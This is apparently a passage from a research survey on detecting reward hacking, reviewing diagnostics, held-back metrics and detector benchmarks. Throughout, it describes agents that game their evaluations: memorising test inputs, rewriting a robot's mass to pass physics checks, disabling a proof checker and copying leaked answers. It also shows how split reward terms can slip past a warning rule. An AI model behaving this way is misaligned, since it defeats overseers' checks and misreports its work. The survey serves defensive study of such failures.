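Suppose a rule flags any component that supplies more than half of the return. It would flag forward moves for policy A, which supply 55%. If the language model splits this component into two terms with different names, each worth 0.01 per move, each supplies 27.5% and the warning disappears. The total reward is the same at every step, so the agent has the same incentive to walk in circles. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because the search ends with any revision that removes the warning, whether or not it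 fixes the reward.

The harm can be large even when the diagnostic is fairly accurate. Suppose 20% of candidate rewards are sound, and a diagnostic passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the faulty ones. Among the rewards that pass, 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 69% are sound. Now suppose the rewards are revised in ways that avoid the warnings, so that half of the faulty ones pass. The sound share of passing rewards then falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.40) = 31%.

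Pan and colleagues raise the same concern about anomaly detectors. They suggest adding a detector to the training objective to discourage unwanted behaviour, but warn that the agent would then optimise against it, so the detector would have to withstand attempts to fool it.

Researchers can study how quickly training exploits a flaw by planting a known bias in a judge, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect checkers, reports an experiment with eight planted biases. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A probe run of 100 steps could therefore miss a flaw that full training would exploit.

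### Code agents scored on held-out tasks

Recent work on coding agents measures these failures with a better evaluation that the agent can't access. SpecBench contains 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can run tests of individual features any number of times. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones.

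The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores rose by about 27 percentage points. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of memorised test inputs.

A gap between the two pass rates isn't always evidence of an exploit. Weaker models had larger gaps, a pattern that ordinary mistakes in combining features would also produce. A gap of zero can also mislead, since some programs on the compiler task had no gap only because they didn't work at all. A diagnoser therefore needs both pass rates, not just the difference between them.

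An earlier study by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, examined agents that repeatedly edit code and keep the changes that score well. In one group of tasks, the agent had to produce faster GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. It received its kernel's speed in isolation, while the hidden evaluation measured the training speed of a whole model that used the kernel. The other group covered problems such as scheduling and packing. The agent received results on a few test cases, and the hidden evaluation used the full set.

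The proxy improved without any real improvement in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the others. On the kernel tasks, the gap between proxy and real-task success rates widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

These rates probably overstate deliberate exploitation. If a kernel accounts for 1% of a model's training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5%, which measurement noise could hide. The study would then label a real speedup as reward hacking. The rates are still good evidence that improving the proxy often did not produce the intended gain.

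The researchers also tested whether the agents could diagnose their own reward hacking. At certain points, each agent reviewed its history of edits and scores for signs of hacking, and any warnings were added to later prompts. The table shows the hacking rate, averaged over three models.

| When the agent reviewed its work | GPU kernels | Other optimisation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
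| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best proxy score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score reduced hacking on the kernels but increased it on the other problems. There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of the steps should work when 10% and 20% don't, so variation between runs may explain part of the pattern. The increase on the other problems is also uncertain because there were only ten of them. Still, the results give no good reason to rely on self-review when the agent continues to optimise the same proxy.

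### Rubric training judged by a separate panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from omissions in the scoring rules. They trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, and a judge model decided which criteria each answer met. A panel of three stronger models, whose verdicts never entered the training reward, then judged the same answers.

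When the training judge was weak, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria it had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. This weighted share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Part of the increase might reflect slower learning instead of more exploitation. Random grading errors keep producing false new credits after the answers stop improving, so the false share of new credits would rise anyway. But the weak judge led to real losses on a separate medical benchmark, where the model trained with it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

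Using a better judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% depended on correctness or on leaving out unwanted content.

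Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a diagnostic that doesn't use the panel. They sample answers with the rubric in the model's prompt, then calculate how much less probable those answers are under the model without the rubric. A small difference means the model already answers as though it had the rubric. Within each training run, this measure correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judges, it also levelled off or reversed partway through training, which the training reward never did.

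This measure gives useful warning of the judge's errors, but it can't detect a requirement that the rubric omits. With the strong judges, it kept improving until the end of training, even though evaluation without a rubric still favoured the original model. The diagnoser would be in the same position as with policy C.

The panel is not an official reward either. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that its members, which are language models, may share blind spots with the training judge. They also ran each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much outcomes vary across random seeds.

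### When an imperfect proxy is better than none

Choosing a policy by a flawed proxy can be better than guessing. In the calculation with 16 candidates and independent errors, choosing by proxy gives an average true quality of 1.25, compared with 0 for choosing at random and 1.77 for choosing by true quality. The designer gets about 71% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

When the choice is between A and B, the room-entry proxy correctly selects B, which has an official score of 93%, while a coin toss would average 48.5%. When C is added, the proxy selects C, which has an official score of 10%, while a random choice among the three would average 36%. The proxy still does slightly better than the training return, which selects A, with an official score of 4%.

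A proxy is most useful for rejecting candidates that clearly fail, such as an agent that never gets through a door it has to pass through. It can also rank the remaining candidates if its errors are unrelated to their quality, the search is short, and the candidates behave much like those on which someone has checked the proxy. It becomes worse than chance when the best-scoring candidates neglect a requirement it doesn't measure. A flaw doesn't make a proxy useless, since four of the nine flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues studied caused no loss of true reward. But designers could not have told from the proxy score which four those were.

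### Held-back metrics

One safeguard is to keep at least one metric out of the training reward, the feedback for revisions and the choice of the winner. In the example with 16 candidates, the winner averages 2.50 on the proxy that selected it. A second proxy with independent errors would give the same winner an average of 1.25, which is its true quality. The difference is the part of the first score that came from error. A second proxy that shares the first one's errors would give the same inflated score.

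Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied this separation to a system that rewrites its own code. Each version of the agent saw public scores while it worked on a set of tasks. The system kept a new version only if it achieved a better private score, on data the agent had not seen. Over eight days it tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven. On GPU kernel tasks, which had played no part in the selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for a version that engineers had developed by hand.

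This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't compare the system with one that selected on public scores, so the private scores may not have caused the improvement. The private score also became a selection target after the first comparison, so the winner's score is probably too high. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agents on four more benchmarks that had never influenced selection.

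A judge kept out of training can fail if it has the same weaknesses as the training judge. In *Checking the Checkers*, training with reasoning models as judges produced outputs that also fooled the separate gold judge. A better safeguard is a metric based on different evidence, such as the robot's final position instead of another rating of the video.

### Rare official checks

A few official scores can reveal a failure that thousands of logged episodes do not show. Suppose the diagnoser gets official scores for five episodes from a policy and rejects the policy if at least three fail. This rule would reject policy C about 99% of the time and policy B 0.3%. If no official score exists, a person who knows the objective could judge the five episodes instead.

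The diagnoser should choose these episodes at random from the final policy. Choosing the episodes with the best proxy scores would hide ordinary failures, and checking an earlier policy would miss any changes from later training. A sudden jump in return is also worth checking, because the agent may have gone through a phase transition.

If five official checks all succeed, the diagnoser can rule out failure rates above about 45% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 10% would require 29 successes in a row. The checks also lose their independence if the designer keeps revising the reward until a policy passes, so each final test needs fresh episodes, and its results should not be used for further revisions.

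### Reporting a proxy result

For policy C, an accurate report would be: "The agent entered the far room in 98 of 100 episodes. We did not measure whether it stopped on the marked square." Reporting this as "98% success" would be false, even though the measurement is correct.

The report should also state how many candidates the designer compared and whether the metric influenced training, revision or selection. A score of 2.50 for a single policy chosen in advance is better evidence than the same score for the best of 16. If the diagnoser obtained official scores, the report should list them separately, with the number of episodes and how the diagnoser chose those episodes.

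## What trajectories alone can establish

A diagnoser can collect strong evidence of reward hacking from rollouts alone, but has to assume something about the goal. No number of rollouts can establish whether the logged behaviour is what the task required, though a handful of official scores can. In tests on cases with known answers, automated detectors ranged from worse than a coin toss to about four correct flags in five, but the tests differ too much to rank the detectors.

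### Why a log cannot prove reward hacking

Rollouts show what an agent did, but calling that behavior reward hacking also requires claiming that the official reward fell or failed to improve. The argument that rollouts cannot establish this claim has two premises.

The first premise is that the same log is compatible with many official rewards. One way to prove this is to define an official reward that gives 1 to every trajectory in the log and 0 to all others. Under that reward, the agent performed perfectly. Less contrived rewards fit too. Policy A's rollouts could come from a task of stopping on a marked square, opening a door or walking as much as possible.

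The second premise is that the behaviour is correct under some of these rewards. If the task is to keep walking, changing from policy B to policy A raises the official score from 20 forward moves per episode to 80. The training return also rises, so the change is an improvement under both rewards. If the task is to stop on the marked square, the same change is reward hacking. The log is identical in both cases, so calling the change reward hacking requires an assumption about the goal.

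Collecting more rollouts would not remove the need for this assumption. The agent learned only from the training reward, so for a given training reward it would behave the same way whatever the official reward was. The log is therefore equally probable under every official reward and can't make one more credible than another. Ten thousand more episodes of policy A would give a more precise estimate of its behavior but no further evidence about the official reward.

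The reward code contains some information about the goal, because its designer wrote it with the goal in mind. A reward of 1.0 for entering the far room suggests that the far room matters. But the diagnoser suspects that the code doesn't match the goal, so the code can't establish what the goal is.

### What the task description adds

One objection is that the task description rules out most of the official rewards that would justify policy A's behaviour, since a designer who asks an agent to take a key, open a door and stop on a square does not want it to walk in circles. If a diagnoser who has read the description gives a total probability of 2% to the goals under which A's behaviour would be right, the probability that A is hacking its reward is 98%. Few designers would wait for more certainty before changing the reward.

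A trajectory can be very strong evidence of reward hacking when the task description is clear. In one *BenchShield* task, an agent had to write a program that generates walking, jumping and running movements for a simulated two-legged robot. The agent's program also rewrote the file that describes the robot, reducing the mass of its parts almost to zero so that nearly any movement would pass the physics checks. The agent later corrected a file path so that this rewriting would work during the evaluation, which makes it hard to believe the rewriting was an accident. Calling this reward hacking still assumes that the task was to move the robot as supplied.

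Other cases depend on details that a short description may omit. In another task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent inferred the groups from the records, while another downloaded the published answers and copied them. Both received the same reward. The two trajectories differ, but downloading a file is cheating only if the task forbids it. The researchers note that a web page can be legitimate evidence in one task and a leaked answer in another.

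BenchShield handles this by having the benchmark's author state the assumption in a file, which specifies the resources the agent may use and what the task is meant to test. The system's verdicts hold relative to that file.

The objection is right about policy A, whose behaviour is wrong under every plausible reading of the task. The underdetermination argument is right when a behaviour is acceptable under some plausible goals but not others, as with policy C, whose log would be the same wherever the marked square was. The tests of detectors mostly measure whether a detector can recognise a violation of a known goal, and they provide little evidence about how to find out the goal.

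### Judging one transcript at a time

In one BenchShield experiment, Claude Opus 5 judged whether an agent had hacked its reward from the task description, the agent's trajectory and the benchmark's own score. Human annotators had already labelled the trajectories, which came from 26 tasks. BenchShield reports a sample size of 40, but its error rates only make sense if there were 40 hacked and 40 legitimate trajectories.

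The model was right 36.4% of the time over three attempts per trajectory. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the hacked trajectories and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones, so it was more likely to flag a legitimate trajectory than a hacked one.

Reversing every majority verdict here would have given an accuracy of about 64%, whereas a detector with no information would be right about half the time. The transcripts therefore contained something related to the answer, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. This differs slightly from the researchers' conclusion that a trajectory alone does not carry enough signal for reliable detection.

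A transcript can show suspicious attempts that had no effect on the score. In one theorem-proving run, for example, the agent tried to edit a stored build and gave up. It then submitted files that turned off part of the proof checker. Both actions appear in the transcript, but only the second affected the result. To tell which one did, the annotators needed evidence from outside the transcript, such as the grader's source code.

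The full system collects such evidence while the agent works. In a separate test of 144 runs, it gave a verdict on 126 and was correct on 96% of those, or 84% of all runs. It didn't certify any of the deliberate exploits as clean. This is good evidence that records from outside the transcript help, but the contrast between 96% and 36.4% exaggerates how much, because nearly a quarter of the 144 runs executed the benchmark's own reference solutions, which should be easy to clear.

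### Comparing trajectories

Detectors do better when they can compare trajectories. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding trajectories, 249 of them benign. A language model wrote the trajectories to illustrate 54 types of reward hacking or their absence. Three software engineers reviewed them and rejected about a fifth of the original set.

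The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it judged trajectories singly and 63% when it judged them in clusters. Deshpande and colleagues describe the 63% as the share of hacks that the model found, but by their own definition it is a macro F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of hacks that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

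Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hacked and the benign trajectories. On TRACE, a coin toss would get about 50%, while a detector that found one hack in eight and never raised a false alarm would get 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this pattern on single trajectories, with perfect precision and very low recall. A low score therefore doesn't mean a detector's flags are unreliable.

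The models were about 35% better at naming the type of hack when they saw a cluster of five trajectories instead of one, and going from five to ten added a smaller improvement. They also did better as the benign share of a cluster rose from 25% to 90%. Ordinary trajectories seem to give the model a baseline that makes a hack easier to recognize. However, at the ratios tested, every cluster of ten would have contained at least one hack, and someone auditing a training run has no such guarantee.

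Even with comparisons, models were fairly good at identifying test tampering but did badly on hacks that depend on context, such as leaked information or manipulation of coding style. They also tended to judge a trajectory free of hacking if the user in it had accepted the result. A user's approval is reasonable evidence about the goal, but it is weak evidence if the user didn't notice the hack.

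Comparison also helps establish when hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents CHERRL, a training environment with a deliberate flaw in its reward. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as certain words, self-praise or a fixed format. The researchers record the two scores separately, so they can see when the model starts to exploit the bonus.

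The onset is defined as the first training step at which two smoothed measures both pass their thresholds. One is the average bonus, with thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12, and the other is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature, with thresholds from 15% to 30%. Each of twelve threshold combinations gives a candidate onset, and the most frequent candidate becomes the reference.

The detectors had to find this step without the reward breakdown. The paper's own detection agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut, measured how common it was and narrowed down where it started. The table shows how far the detectors' estimates were from the reference onset, summed over six training runs.

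| Detector | Language model | Total error | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent | Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 0 |
| General coding agent | Qwen3.5-plus | 198 steps | 0 |
| General coding agent | Claude Opus | 274 steps | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | Qwen3.5-plus | 217 steps over three runs | 3 |

The fixed monitor examined samples from 16 steps separately. It used the same language model as the best detector, so the difference between them comes from the method. A version that also received the total score did no better, with an error of 300 steps over the three runs it detected. This agrees with TRACE's finding that a hack is harder to recognise in isolation.

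The detection agent's average error was 20 steps. One run accounts for 82 of the 120 steps of total error. The onset in that run was unclear because the model adopted the rewarded format so gradually that the twelve candidate onsets ranged from step 301 to step 443.

An agent can estimate the onset of hacking closely and still misidentify the cause. In a run that rewarded self-praise, the general coding agent with Qwen3.5-plus placed the onset only 12 steps late but attributed the change to a formatting exploit. A designer who relied on that diagnosis would have repaired the wrong part of the reward. Because all six runs contained hacking and each had a single planted bias, the onset errors cannot be used to estimate how often the agent would raise false alarms or how well it would handle several biases at once.

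CHERRL also reports that models learned to exploit a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took more than 450 steps to emerge on both datasets, while specific words and a warm tone took between 68 and 116. The earliest hacks may therefore be the hardest to distinguish from progress, because use of the shortcut and answer quality initially rise together.

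### Finding the hack in a long run

A detector that flags a run must also locate the hack, or someone has to read the whole transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 trajectories from agents doing machine-learning research. The median trajectory contains over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

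Natural hacks were rare and covered few types when the instructions prohibited them, so Li and colleagues inserted artificial hacks into 128 of the trajectories and changed the later outputs to match. The other 41 contain natural hacks. The detectors had to identify the offending commands by number.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average precision of 69.7%, recall of 72.6% and F1 of 64.9%. The other seven models had F1 scores between 32.3% and 61.5%. On a run with one hacking command, a detector that named the right command and one wrong one would get an F1 of 67%. Those two commands would be a very useful shortlist for someone who would otherwise have to check 264.

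HackBench's results may overstate how well detectors find natural hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts for candidates before people audited them, so any natural hack it missed could not enter the benchmark. All 169 trajectories contain hacks, so a program that labelled every run as hacked would always be right. HackBench therefore measures how well a detector locates a hack in a run already known to contain one.

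### Changing the conditions

Stored rollouts cannot show what the agent would have done in slightly different circumstances. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) tests this by changing the conditions and checking whether the score stays high. For reinforcement-learning agents, the changes are to physics parameters, boundary conditions or observation noise. If a small change to the physics removes most of an agent's reward, the agent was probably exploiting a fault in the simulator.

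Let Δₑ be the average drop in score after changes to features the agent might exploit, and Δ꜀ the average drop after changes to features that matter for the task. The test statistic is

G = Δₑ / (Δₑ + Δ꜀ + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends mainly on the exploitable features. The researchers choose the threshold for a flag using examples that people have labelled.

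Akter and colleagues illustrate the idea with two summaries by language models, both of which a judge model scored above 8 out of 10. For the first, the drops were Δₑ = 0.31 and Δ꜀ = −0.12, so G was 1.63, and human raters gave it 5.1. For the second, the drops were 0.08 and 0.15, so G was 0.35, and human raters gave it 7.9. Akter and colleagues state that G always lies between 0 and 1, but this fails when one of the drops is negative, as in the first summary.

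In the invented task, the designer could prevent the agent from putting the key down. Policy A would then lose five of its six pick-ups, worth 1.0 of its return of 2.91, if the rest of its behaviour stayed the same. Policy B would lose nothing. The test still requires someone to assume that repeated pick-ups are an exploitable feature and not part of the task's goal.

Across 15 environments and five training algorithms, the method had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. These are strong results, but the method uses much more than trajectories. It reruns the agent under perturbed conditions, and the full framework also tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true objective, which requires official scores or human judgements. In the language-model experiments, correlation tracking without the perturbations had an F1 of 69.4%, compared with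 73.4% for the full framework, so measuring the true objective was enough to get most of the performance.

### Why the results cannot be ranked

The five tests ask for different decisions, supply different information and use different measures.

| Test | Decision | Information besides the rollout | Share of cases with hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BenchShield*, transcripts only | Is this run hacked? | Task and benchmark score | Apparently half | 36.4% accuracy |
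| Deshpande and colleagues | Is this trajectory hacked? | None, or other trajectories | 52% | 45% or 63% macro F1 |
| CHERRL | When did hacking begin? | Rubrics, total scores and the rest of the training run | All | Average error of 20 steps |
| Li and colleagues | Which commands are the hack? | Task instructions | All | 64.9% F1 |
| Akter and colleagues | Is this episode hacked? | New runs under changed conditions | About 18% to 26%, depending on the algorithm | 78.4% precision, 81.7% recall |

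Even a single detector would score very differently on these measures. Suppose it flags 80% of hacked rollouts and 20% of legitimate ones. Its accuracy is 80% regardless of how many rollouts are hacked. Its precision is 80% if half of the rollouts are hacked, 50% if a fifth are, and 17% if one in twenty is.

Planted hacks have reliable labels, but those invented by a language model may be more obvious than hacks that emerge in training, or obvious in different ways. Labels for these natural hacks depend on what the annotators could recognise. Nobody has run all these detectors on the same rollouts with the same information, so the higher figures are not evidence of a better method.

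### How rare hacking changes the meaning of a flag

Most of these tests contain far more hacking than a diagnoser should expect in an ordinary log. If 5% of 1,000 rollouts are hacked, the detector with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate flags 40 of the 50 hacked rollouts and 190 of the 950 legitimate ones. Only about 17% of its 230 flags are correct.

The absence of a flag is fairly reassuring, because only 10 of the 770 unflagged rollouts are hacked. At this base rate, half of the flags would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 4%.

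Better detectors' flags also become less reliable when gaming is rarer. In their language-model experiments, Akter and colleagues found gaming in 17.1% of cases. Their method had a recall of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 6.2%, and about three-quarters of its flags were correct. If only 5% of cases involved gaming and the error rates stayed the same, about 40% of the flags would be correct.

The true base rate of reward hacking is hard to guess. BenchShield's annotators found hacking in 314 (69%) of the 456 trajectories they judged, which were drawn from more than 31,000 public runs. If no other run contained hacking, the rate across all the runs would be about 1%, but it could be almost anywhere above that.

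In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured hacking rates more directly. They planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games, such as a hidden file with the solution, and used a program to record whenever an agent exploited one. Averaged over 12 language models, 34.8% of trajectories exploited a planted bug in the game's code, but only 3.8% tampered with the opponent's instructions. For the detector in the example, 68% of flags would be correct at the higher rate and 14% at the lower one.

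Models differed just as much, with the share of trajectories in which an agent read the hidden solution ranging from 0% to 56.3%. In most settings, hacking also became more common as the games got harder. A base rate from one model or task therefore does not reliably predict the rate for another.

Hacking also clusters within a run. When Roth and colleagues let agents remember earlier games, an agent that had cheated once was much more likely to cheat again. Ten flagged episodes from one training run may all reflect the same exploit, so they are weaker evidence about other runs than ten from separate runs.

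A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would flag 70 of the 230 rollouts the first detector flagged, 32 of them hacked and 38 legitimate, so 46% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two language models are unlikely to make independent mistakes. On TRACE, the three best models gave the same verdict about 91% of the time.

### An order for the checks

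These results support starting with checks that can cover every rollout and saving more resource-intensive checks for cases where they could change the verdict. Before running any checks, the diagnoser should write down what the task requires and which shortcuts it forbids, because otherwise the checks can only find unusual behaviour.

Diagnosis should start with log statistics such as contribution ratios, trigger rates and counts of excess repetition, because a program can calculate them for thousands of episodes without any new training. Investigators should use these statistics to select rollouts for inspection, not to decide whether an agent is reward hacking, since the threshold rule for high return with low success raised false alarms even on agents that were making progress.

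The next step is to compare each suspicious rollout with ordinary ones from the same task, and late checkpoints with early ones. TRACE and CHERRL both suggest that this works better than reading the suspicious rollout alone. The comparison set should include plenty of rollouts that no statistic has flagged, and the detector should have the option of labeling none of the set as hacked. The reviewer should name the exact events that make up the suspected hack so someone else can check them.

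If the comparison points to a particular reward term, the designer can test whether that term causes the behaviour by removing it and retraining. Changing the environment for the existing agent is quicker because it requires only new rollouts. Neither test shows that the behaviour was wrong, but both can rule out a mistaken explanation, such as the formatting exploit in the self-praise run.

Official evaluations come last because they are scarce, and the earlier checks make each one more informative. Suppose the designer can run only five evaluations. In the example with 1,000 rollouts, five chosen at random have a 23% chance of including at least one hacked rollout. The chance rises to 62% if the designer chooses from rollouts that the log statistics flagged, and to 95% if an independent comparison also flagged them.

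The designer should still reserve some official evaluations for randomly chosen rollouts, because the earlier checks would not flag a policy like C.
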